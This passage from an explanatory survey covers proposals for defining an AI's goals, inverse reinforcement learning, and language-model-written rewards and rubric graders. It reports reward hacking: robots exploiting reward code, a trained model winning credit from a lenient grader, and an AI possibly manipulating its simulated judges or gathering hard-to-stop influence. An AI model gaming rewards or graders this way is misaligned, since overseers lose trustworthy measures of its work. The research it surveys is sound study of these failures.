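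One commenter tested this hope with a variant that replaces the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition then recovers the data by brute force, so the goal is mathematically the same. People still know that it condemns torture, because they know whose brain it was, but an AI that studies only the formula cannot work this out. The scheme therefore depends on the AI connecting the formula to a person in the outside world. Christiano himself had doubts about this step, though he expected a properly formulated decision theory to allow it.

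Others worried about the simulated person. One reader compared the set-up to being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question, which might drive someone mad or make them answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power could first create a very pleasant environment and a community of colleagues for themselves. But he conceded that the person's values might change in other ways. For example, they might start to care more about hypothetical people after discovering that they existed only hypothetically themselves.

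### People in predicted futures

Nine years later, Christiano published a different definition in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). This definition assumes that developers have already solved the report's main problem, so that the AI honestly answers simple questions about the futures it predicts.

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock a door. It predicts a future for each choice, and each future contains a version of the user tomorrow. Today's user asks what happened to each version, learns that one of them missed a meal, and chooses which one they would rather trust with further decisions. The AI then predicts whom that version would choose from all the people in all the futures it is considering, and repeats this many times. It picks the action that the last person chosen would like best. Today's user only judges about a day ahead, and leaves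 harder questions to people who have had longer to learn.

Christiano and colleagues offer this definition to illustrate how honest answers to simple questions might be enough to guide a powerful AI, so Christiano's reasons for abandoning the 2012 version must partly be inferred. But the changes match the complaints about that version. The new version needs no brain recording and no one reflecting alone in an imaginary world. Its delegates mostly live ordinary lives, in futures that the AI has to predict anyway. It also gives the AI an immediate task, keeping people fed and safe. The 2012 goal offered no moral guidance until the AI had worked out something about a vast computation, and one reader feared that an AI might "eat the universe" for the resources to run it.

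One objection is that small errors could add up over a long chain of delegates. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already take this risk without AI, since the choices they make today affect who they will be tomorrow. They also don't expect the AI to predict the opinions of distant delegates in any detail. It only has to keep people safe, acquire "flexible influence" on their behalf, and use it once they have decided what they want. This makes the inference easier, but it also makes mistakes more dangerous, because an AI that gathers influence for the wrong delegates would be very hard to stop.

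Manipulation is a more serious problem for the plan. For example, a person might watch a ten-second advertisement and decide five years later to devote their life to making paperclips, without noticing anything wrong in between. The proposed remedy is to compare many possible versions of this person who watched different advertisements that were equally acceptable in advance. Almost all of them would think the paperclips are a bad idea, so the AI should not act on the judgement of the one exception. For similar reasons, people in one future would judge a different future, so the AI could not improve its score by making the people in a bad future easy to please.

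Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own remedy. If people slowly lost their reason in most possible atmospheres and stayed sane only in the normal one, the typical verdict would come from people who had lost their reason. They therefore propose starting from the average verdict but letting arguments override it, such as the argument that people reason best in conditions like those they are adapted to. They consider this plausible, but say that it needs much more work and that the AI may not be able to answer questions about futures that could have happened but didn't.

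### Looking for a person inside the world model

Developers may not need to ask the AI questions if they can find the person in its world model and calculate what that person is trying to achieve. In one such proposal, Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI would look for the agents that caused it to exist, work out which of them is its user, and help that user.

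*Finding Goals in the World Model*, by three participants in a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, describes a proposal similar to PreDCA but simpler and less rigorous. Developers would train a world model only to predict observations. One program would locate the operator in the model and estimate the operator's policy, using everything the model has learned from psychology, neuroscience and other people's behaviour. Another would infer the operator's utility function from that policy. A search procedure would then look for actions that score well on that utility function.

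The inference needs a measure of how good a policy π is at achieving a goal U:

g(π, U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as π on U)

If one random policy in a thousand does as well, g is about 10. The probability of each candidate goal is then proportional to

2^(−K(U)) × 2^g(π, U),

where K(U) is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes U. The formula therefore favours goals that are simple and that the person is good at achieving.

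Suppose a man always chooses flights that get him to his meetings on time, except once, when he booked the wrong day. Suppose also that the goal "arrive on time" takes 20 bits to describe, and that one random policy in 2³⁰ achieves it as well as he does. The goal's weight is then 2³⁰/2²⁰, or 2¹⁰. The goal "arrive on time, except on that one Tuesday" makes his record perfect, so only one random policy in 2³³ matches him, but it takes 35 bits, so its weight is 2³³/2³⁵, or 2⁻². The formula therefore makes the simpler goal 4,096 times as probable and treats the missed meeting as a mistake. The proposal expresses doubt that simplicity and skill should be weighted equally, and suggests finding the best balance by testing simple agents whose goals are known.

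A chess program, a thermometer or evolution could have a simpler goal than a human being and pursue it better, so the formula might pick one of them instead. The authors accept that the program for recognising the operator would have to be very robust, and note that PreDCA's search for the AI's causes would reduce the work that program has to do. A second objection is that people have no utility function. The authors hope that people are close enough to having one. If they aren't, the method would return a simple goal whose best outcomes the operator would reject. The authors think this is less likely, but say that only experiments could settle it.

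They implemented the calculation only for a toy case with a few possible goals, policies and environments. They also found it unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running inside a neural network. Kosoy's theory has a mathematical test for this, which counts a computation as running if the agent's knowledge rules out every other possible output. A commenter asked why anyone who could identify these programs would need the rest of the mathematics, since they could look at which goals become active in the model when the AI talks to its operator. That seems right, and it suggests that reading the world model is most of the difficulty. All three authors also became more worried that the trained parts of the system would develop goals of their own.

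### Real people, strong optimisers and wrong references

| Proposal | What goes in | What fixes the goal | The people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Models of everyone's minds | What wiser versions of them would agree on | Hypothetical |
| Value learner | The agent's observations | A probability rule from the designers | Real, if the rule treats their behaviour as evidence |
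| Christiano's 2012 definition | One person's brain data | A number chosen after unlimited reflection | Hypothetical |
| The 2021 definition | Predicted futures and honest answers about them | A chain of chosen delegates | Predicted, and only some will ever exist |
| PreDCA and its relative | The world model's picture of the operator | Simple goals that the operator achieves well | Real, but also in situations they never face |

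Only real people can say that the machine has misunderstood them, but the hypothetical ones are harder to flatter or deceive. The 2021 definition is meant to combine these advantages by using judges who resemble real people but don't live in the future they are judging.

A strong optimiser puts the most pressure on whatever part of a definition it can influence. In Christiano's 2012 version, this could include the simulated people, even though they are hypothetical. They examine the AI to decide what number to return, and one reader argued that the AI could behave in a way that leads them to choose something easy to maximise. Another suggested that the simulation should accept no input from the AI. But Christiano's version leaves the simulated people free to simulate the AI, and he wanted them to be able to reward it for replacing itself with a better design. None of the five definitions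 comes with a proof that it would withstand a machine much more capable than its designers, and Yudkowsky's is too imprecise for anyone to attempt one.

Uncertainty about the goal may not help if the reference picks out the wrong thing. An executor who is unsure what the sister would want has a reason to ask people who knew her, but one who has identified the wrong woman will ask the wrong people and become more confident. Similarly, a value learner with a bad rule for P(U | h) would gather evidence and converge on a bad goal, and an AI built around the thermometer would study the thermometer. Yudkowsky's plan deals most clearly with this kind of mistake, since the Last Judge could reject the outcome without knowing what had gone wrong. But the off switch is available only until the programmers set the AI "irrevocably in motion", after which any correction has to come from the extrapolation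 itself.

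## Inferring goals from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning

Several of the proposals above depend on inferring a person's goal from their behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this problem in 1998 and called it inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and looking for the reward function behind it. According to an overview on LessWrong, one of his reasons for posing the problem was that nobody can directly observe the reward functions of people and animals.

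### One behaviour, many rewards

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and found that there are a great many. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes every policy equally good. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Other ambiguities matter more in practice. A woman who has paid for extra legroom on her last eight trips may want the legroom or the early boarding that comes with the same fare. If an airline sold them separately, an assistant would need to know which she wanted. Seeing her buy the combined fare more times wouldn't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine a unique reward function.

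From the reward functions that fit the observed policy, Ng and Russell's algorithms choose the one under which that policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find this function efficiently, but an agent that receives only the result has no information about the other reward functions that fit equally well.

### Choices as evidence

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the candidate rewards and gave each a probability. For a reward function R and a record of the actions a₁, a₂, … that a person took in situations s₁, s₂, …,

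P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(R) is the prior, and the other factors together make up the likelihood. Multiplying the choices together like this assumes that the person is trying to maximise their total reward, isn't experimenting, and follows the same policy throughout.

The human model supplies the probability of each choice. The usual one is

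P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b)),

where exp(x) is e, about 2.718, to the power x, and the sum runs over every available action b. Q(s, a) is the value of an action, meaning the total discounted reward the person can expect if they take it and then act as well as possible. Under this model people usually choose well, and they make small mistakes more often than costly ones. Researchers call it Boltzmann rationality, after a formula of the same shape in physics.

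The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, so they provide no evidence about the person's goals. As β grows, the person comes closer to always taking the best action.

Suppose the woman wants either to save money or to save time, with equal probability. A website offers her a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. If she wants to save money, the cheap flight is worth one unit more to her than the fast one, and if she wants to save time, it is worth one unit less. She books the cheap flight. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, if she wants to save money, and about 0.27 if she wants to save time. Because the two goals were equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability that she wants to save money is also about 0.73.

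Each cheap booking multiplies the odds that the goal is to save money by e^β. At β = 1, three cheap bookings give odds of e³, about 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95 per cent. At β = 3, one cheap booking gives the same result.

| β | How often she books the flight that suits her less | Posterior after one cheap booking | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 95% |
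| 3 | 5% | 95% | 99.99% |

A fast booking offsets the evidence from one cheap booking, so three cheap flights and one fast one leave the posterior at 88 per cent when β is 1. The inference also depends on which flights were available. If the fast flight had sold out, she would have booked the cheap one whatever her goal, so the booking would be no evidence of what she wanted.

Somebody has to choose or estimate β, and its value affects how confident the agent becomes. If the woman's true β is 1 but the agent assumes 3, then in 27 per cent of cases the agent will be 95 per cent sure of the wrong goal after one booking. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

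When many rewards fit the behaviour equally well, only the prior can separate them. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. If most situations are neutral, the prior can favour rewards near zero. For a task with a clear goal, it can favour a few high rewards and many low ones. They also proved that, when the expert acts optimally and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's method implicitly uses a prior that favours values close to zero and returns the single most probable reward under it. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average of the posterior, because the posterior typically has several peaks. In tests on simulated agents in random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's.

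### How people read each other's goals

Psychologists have used almost the same mathematics to describe how people understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) use the term "inverse planning" for running a model of rational planning backwards, from a person's actions to their goal. They give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, and runs back the other way. She may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand that the observer knows nothing about.

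In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. They were told that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then rated how likely it was that the alien had each goal in mind at an earlier point.

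Baker and colleagues compared people's average ratings with the predictions of three versions of inverse planning and a rule of thumb. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the ratings.

| Model | Correlation with ratings during the path | Correlation with ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
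| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Rule of thumb: the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb does nearly as well as the best model because most of the paths have one obvious interpretation. It fails when the latest step is ambiguous and the evidence comes from earlier in the path. In some mazes, for example, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to B. When the alien went around the wall anyway, participants thought B less likely, although they had judged A and B about equally likely when the alien took the same path past a solid wall. They were reasoning about what the alien would have done if it had wanted B, as inverse planning does.

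These correlations compare the model with people's ratings, so they show that it resembles human judgement in simple mazes, but not how often that judgement is right. The best-fitting β depends on which goals the observer considers. In the first experiment, it was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2 for the model with changing goals. An observer that considers only fixed goals has to attribute a detour to carelessness, which lowers β and makes every other step weaker evidence too.

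### A written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also a kind of behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the reward it receives as an observation about what the designer wants, not as the definition. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that would produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

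P(written reward | true reward, imagined situations) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour).

Here β measures how well the designer writes rewards. The written reward need not belong to the same family as the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, requires only a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior, so a designer could write a simple reward even when the true one is complicated.

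Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. An agent can likewise infer why a designer wrote one reward rather than another.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives it no penalty. In the situations she imagined, adding a heavy lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour. Her reward function is therefore no evidence about lava, and the posterior for the lava penalty is the same as the prior.

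The robot also needs a decision rule that takes this uncertainty into account. Suppose it thinks driving through a patch of lava is equally likely to give a reward of −10, 0 or +10, while going around gives −4. The average reward for driving through is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample rewards from the posterior and plan for the worst one. The worst case is −10 for driving through and −4 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

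They tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading for lava that Alice had never used. In the harder version, it saw only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, with no label for lava. The robot that inferred the intended reward touched lava in fewer runs than one that took the written reward literally. The difference was clearest when the written reward scored the raw numbers. Both robots had much more trouble avoiding lava when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

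Another version imitated the boat race. During training, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain, so a reward based on either would have worked. On the test maps, one sensor misread lava as a target and the other did not. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors detected.

The method has clear drawbacks. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a giant pot of gold. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be necessary. They also used a simulated designer whose mistakes were random rather than systematic, and the true reward had to be among the candidates.

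The method also depends on knowing which situations the designer had in mind. CoastRunners contained the lagoon, but the researchers who used its score weren't thinking about it. If someone specified the whole game as the situation the researchers had in mind, the method would treat circling for points, which it is meant to prevent, as behaviour they had foreseen and wanted.

### Computing the posterior at scale

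For years, Bayesian versions of this inference worked only on small problems. The likelihood requires Q, and finding Q for a single candidate reward means solving a planning problem. The usual way to estimate the posterior is to take a random walk through the space of rewards, comparing thousands of candidates. Methods that return a single reward with no measure of uncertainty have worked on much larger problems, including route planning for Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic.

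Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this cost by working in the opposite direction. They infer a distribution over the values Q and then calculate the rewards from it, using

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next situation).

Calculating rewards from values takes one step, while the reverse takes a long calculation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same idea but still relies on slow sampling. The 2026 method trains a neural network to output a best guess for each value, the uncertainty of that guess, and how the values vary together. It needs further approximations to keep the calculation fast.

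Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on 100 random grids of 8 by 8 squares, small enough for the sampling method to serve as a reference. Each simulated expert gave five demonstrations of five steps. The network's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier fast method, which was badly overconfident. They then applied the method to the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, using 20 demonstrations and only the pixels on the screen, a first for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The resulting policies scored about as well as those of a strong method that does not estimate uncertainty.

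No reference posterior is available for Space Invaders, so the intervals could be checked only on the small grids. The simulated experts also chose their actions by the same Boltzmann formula that the inference assumes. The experiments therefore show that the method can compute the posterior well when the human model is right, but real people may not follow that model.

When demonstrations come from people with different goals, an average of their rewards may fit none of them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) presents a method that infers how many kinds of goal there are. On a 10-by-10 grid, it perfectly separated experts who liked red objects from experts who liked blue ones, but the separation was poor when a third group was added. One grid had no blue objects, so the experts who liked blue could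 only avoid red, and their paths overlapped with those of the third group. Better computation could not have fixed this, because no path on that grid could show a preference for blue.

Inference can be much faster when the candidates are a list of goals rather than every possible reward function. Tan Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* describes one such method. It assumes that people plan only a limited way ahead, which is more realistic than perfect planning and takes less computation to simulate. The program processes between 10 and 75 actions a second on one processor, and can recognise what someone was trying to do even when their plan fails. An extended version first generates plausible goals from what the person has achieved so far, then weighs them against the actions. It matched the accuracy of exact inference over up to 800 goals. A further extension treats instructions as evidence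 alongside actions.

The reward models that companies use to train language models rely on a similar model of human choice. People compare two answers, and the reward model learns scores such that the probability of preferring an answer grows with its advantage in score. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options. But *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that the standard version gives each answer a single score, with no estimate of uncertainty. Training also commonly turns a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference into the same label. One remedy is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Another is to make only the last layer of the network Bayesian. Either takes much less computation than a full posterior, but covers less of the uncertainty.

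### From small models to a general world model

In most of these programs, a researcher has already decided what the person can do, what each action leads to and which goals are possible. Language models can take over some of that work. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn a description of a situation into a small model written as a program, including the possible goals and what the person can see. A separate Bayesian program then did the inverse planning. In one set of puzzles, players collected keys to open doors and reach gems, and the written rules changed how many keys a door needed. The combined system matched human judgements more closely than larger language models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, which had to answer directly. It also did better than a version in which the language model wrote the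 model of the situation but estimated the probabilities itself.

A language model can also replace the Boltzmann formula. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses the probability a language model assigns to an action, given a goal and a belief, as the likelihood. The human model then comes from what the language model learned about people, so nobody has to set β.

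A general world model such as LawZero's Predictor would estimate the probability of a goal directly, from everything in its data. Suppose the woman books an expensive, slow flight on Thursday. A small model that includes only two possible goals, saving money and saving time, has to treat this as a mistake. A general model could include other explanations, such as that she has heard about Friday's strike, that her employer is paying, or that she clicked on the wrong date, and estimate how common each one is. Its Explainer would suggest plausible goals, as part of Tan's program does, but would not be limited to a fixed set.

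The disadvantage of a general model is that its assumptions about how goals lead to choices are harder to inspect. They are spread through the weights of a network, so researchers would have to discover them by testing the model's answers. If a small model gives mistakes too much weight as evidence of a person's goals, a researcher can lower β and run it again. On a small enough grid, they can also compare its answers with a nearly exact posterior. That comparison isn't possible for a question like why someone booked a flight, because nobody can calculate the exact posterior over all the possible reasons.

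## Language models that turn instructions into rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what people do, but people usually say what they want. Since 2022, researchers have used language models to turn a person's words into a reward, then trained an agent on that reward in the ordinary way. In most of these systems, the language model interprets the words before the agent does any real work. The agent receives only a score, and once trained, it keeps no record of how uncertain the interpretation was. LawZero's scaffold would instead query its Predictor whenever it had to choose an action.

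### Four routes from words to a score

| Method | What the language model receives | What it returns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring behaviour | A description of the wanted behaviour and a record of what the agent did | A verdict | The agent trains on the verdict, tries again and gets a new one |
| Setting parameters | A task description and a reward function with adjustable numbers | The numbers | A controller looks for movements that score well |
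| Writing code | A task description and the variables in a simulator | A program that computes the reward | The agent trains on the program, then the language model sees the results and revises it |
| Grading against principles or rubrics | A prompt, one or more answers, and written criteria | A preference, or a mark for each criterion | Training makes highly rated answers more likely |

An early example of the first method is *Reward Design with Language Models* by Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), who used GPT-3 as the reward function. According to *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), their prompt contained the task, the user's objective, a text record of the episode's outcome, and a question asking whether this outcome satisfied the objective. GPT-3's answer became the reward. The user described the objective once, before training, or gave a few examples instead. On all three tasks, the resulting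 agents did better than agents whose reward came from supervised learning on labelled examples.

According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Language to Rewards, a 2023 system by Wenhao Yu and colleagues, translates a task description into the parameters of a reward function for simulated robots. The robot's controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and picks movements that score well, so the system can follow a new instruction without first training a new policy.

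Two other systems from 2023, Text2Reward and Eureka, have the language model write the whole reward function. Text2Reward revises its code after a person describes what went wrong. In Eureka, GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes several candidate rewards, and reinforcement learning trains an agent on each. GPT-4 then receives a summary of the training statistics and improves on the best candidate. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka is still a common baseline, and *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) reran its loop with GPT-6 Astra.

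Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used written principles to train language models themselves. A model compares two answers to the same prompt in the light of a principle, and its choices replace people's in training the reward model. The principles are the same for every task. Rubric-based training, which spread in 2025, uses separate criteria for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight w, which is negative for features an answer should avoid. The reward is

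R = (Σ w for wanted features present + Σ |w| for unwanted features absent) / Σ |w|.

Suppose a rubric for the Lisbon request has a weight of 5 for "leaves on Friday", 3 for "states the full fare" and −2 for "recommends hotels". An answer that does all three scores (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8, and leaving out the hotels raises this to 1. An answer that recommends a flight landing too late for the woman's dinner can also score 1, because no criterion covers the dinner.

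*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a mathematical answer against the known solution is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics extend the same kind of training to medicine, science and writing, where a single check is not enough.

### One instruction becomes a program

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that follows Eureka's loop but adds a model that can watch videos of the trained agent. The paper includes the complete code for an example in which the instruction is for a simulated humanoid robot to walk to a box, place both hands firmly behind it, and push it smoothly to a target without losing balance.

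GPT-5 first split the instruction into seven subtasks. It then wrote a reward with twelve components, each between 0 and 1, and chose a weight for each:

reward = 0.15 × hand contact + 0.15 × closeness to target + 0.10 × forward speed + … + 8.0 × box at target.

The reward program reduces a range of possible intentions to a single score. To write it, GPT-5 had to choose one list of subtasks and then exact numbers. It turned "smoothly" into a preference for moving the box at about 0.4 metres per second without turning it. A person might want half that speed for a box of glasses, or twice that speed to clear a doorway. The weights determine how much a loss of contact matters compared with slow progress, and the total doesn't show which component was low. GPT-5 could perhaps have estimated how likely each interpretation was, but the program has no way to include such an estimate.

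An agent that averages over a posterior also ends up with one number per action, but it updates those numbers when it gets new evidence about the person, while the weights in the reward code change only when something rewrites the code. For the humanoid tasks, RDA writes eight candidate programs per round. These could serve as a rough sample of possible readings of the instruction, but RDA keeps only the program whose robot gets the best rating.

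With the first program, the robot leaned its torso against the box and pushed, which was not the intended behaviour. The code averaged the contact scores of the two hands, so a score of 0.9 for the left hand and 0 for the right still counted as 0.45. GPT-5 evaluated the video, gave the hand-contact subtask half marks, and attributed this to the rewards for moving the box outweighing the reward for contact. Its revision multiplies the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hand scores, so a robot that pushes with one hand gets no reward for moving the box forward.

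Another problem with the first program is that success ends the episode, while the other eleven components together give up to 1.10 at every step. Without discounting, a robot that waits just short of the target could collect more than the 8.0 success bonus in about ten steps. In the published example, the robot did stay pressed against the box, close to the target but not on it, until time ran out. Lee and colleagues do not attribute this to the bonus, and the robot may just have been imprecise. But GPT-5 diagnosed a similar problem in another task, where a robot that was supposed to plug in a charger hovered in front of the socket because hovering already earned a high reward.

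### Comparisons with rewards that experts wrote

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. They measured success with each benchmark's test, and alignment by having GPT-4.1 watch videos and rate how well the robot had followed the instruction. On the tabletop tasks, RDA succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, Eureka in 87 per cent, and agents trained on the detailed rewards that came with the benchmark in 74 per cent. On the humanoid tasks, RDA's success rate was 42 per cent and Eureka's was slightly higher, but Eureka's alignment score was 0.47, compared with 0.70 for RDA. Eureka's humanoid delivered a package by throwing it. Agents trained on human-written rewards had a success rate of 8 per cent and an alignment score of 0.25.

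Expert-written rewards are harder to beat when experts have spent years on them. GT Sophy is a superhuman racing agent for the video game Gran Turismo, and specialists in reinforcement learning and game design refined its reward over time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to match GT Sophy starting from a single, deliberately vague instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

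In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, a filter kept five, and the researchers trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs, using video and data from the game. One of the researchers then commented on the winner, and GPT-4o used the comments in the next round. The researchers repeated this four-round process ten times. They measured sportsmanship by the time an agent spent touching other cars and the time it spent off the track, and disqualified any agent that did worse on either measure than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

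| Method | Agents within the limits | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance to the leading car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Several rewards per round, language-model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
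| Expert human player | – | – | 549 m |

Generated rewards can therefore compete with very good expert ones, but the system's reliability depended mostly on a person's comments. GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges on 74 per cent of pairs, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another (79 per cent), so poor judgement of racing does not explain why the comments mattered so much.

All 200 of GPT-4o's reward functions penalised collisions and leaving the track and rewarded progress, and 59 per cent had a component for clean overtaking. Ma and colleagues could make almost any of these functions agree with their best one just by adjusting the weights. The functions therefore had similar components but weighted them differently. Those weights determine how much speed to give up for good manners, which is also the part of the instruction that a person would be most likely to leave unsaid.

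Later systems search for rewards more efficiently. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) describe ARBO, in which a language-model agent can consult the complete record of earlier attempts, including failed ones, before writing new code. On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, with the same language model and a limit of 128 candidate rewards, ARBO reached an average success rate of 0.918, compared with 0.792 for Eureka. Agents rewarded only for success reached 0.014, which is why researchers use detailed rewards. But ARBO works only with text and numbers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail to detect when a policy scores well by moving unnaturally.

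The ranking of these systems depends on the test. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Eureka did better than REvolve, an evolutionary system. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, found REvolve to be the strongest of six published methods. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. Two new systems that combined a few simple choices then took first and second place.

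Two of these researchers watched videos of the trained robots, which cast doubt on the scores. Of 67 policies for walking and crawling, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the two researchers judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

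In these cases, people had written the benchmark's reward. When a language model searches for code that maximises such a measure, the resulting code will reflect the measure's gaps, however well the model understands the instruction. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) replaces the human-written measure with one that the language model derives from the task description. This saves work, but if the model misreads the task, the reward and the test can both be wrong in the same way.

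### Watching the robot

Numerical feedback can't distinguish a package that slides to its target from one that flies there, so RDA's main fix is to add video analysis. On two representative tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) tried a similar fix on robots that had to move in a particular style. They give the example of a four-legged robot that is told to trot but instead pulls itself along with its front legs, dragging the hind ones. Their system, also called ROOT, uses a video model to describe such faults and keeps a tree of past rewards so it can return to an earlier version when a revision makes things worse. In pairwise comparisons, people preferred its results to those of other methods 51 to 63 per cent of the time, a fairly modest advantage.

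The alignment scores in these experiments probably overstate the gains. RDA improves its rewards until GPT-5 accepts a video of the result, which is then scored by GPT-4.1, a model from the same company. Sadikoglu and colleagues also scored trotting directly in the simulator, combining survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness. Language to Rewards, which they reran with a newer language model, scored 9.8 per cent and ROOT scored 86.8 per cent, but the video model rated the two almost equally, at 4.61 and 4.67 out of 5.

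Human viewers have the same difficulty when success depends on something they can't see. In the Anthropic and Edinburgh study, the two raters' judgements of task completion correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at 0.36 on tasks such as scratching an itch, where the force of contact matters. A video model needs data on forces and speeds as well as images.

### Graders that give credit too easily

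When a language model grades another model's answers, training rewards whatever the grader accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when this raises the score without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to answer medical and science questions. One language model graded the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger ones (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the grading afterwards. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the grader had newly marked as satisfied were rejected by all three panel models.

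With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Most of the apparent new progress late in training was therefore due to grader error. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model's score peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. Its training reward did not reflect this decline. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in the medical experiment.

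The grader made ordinary mistakes, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied what the criterion required, or addressed a related topic instead. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made about a seventh as many mistakes, with each type accounting for nearly the same share. With this grader, the panel rejected 15 to 21 per cent of new credits in medicine and 19 to 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

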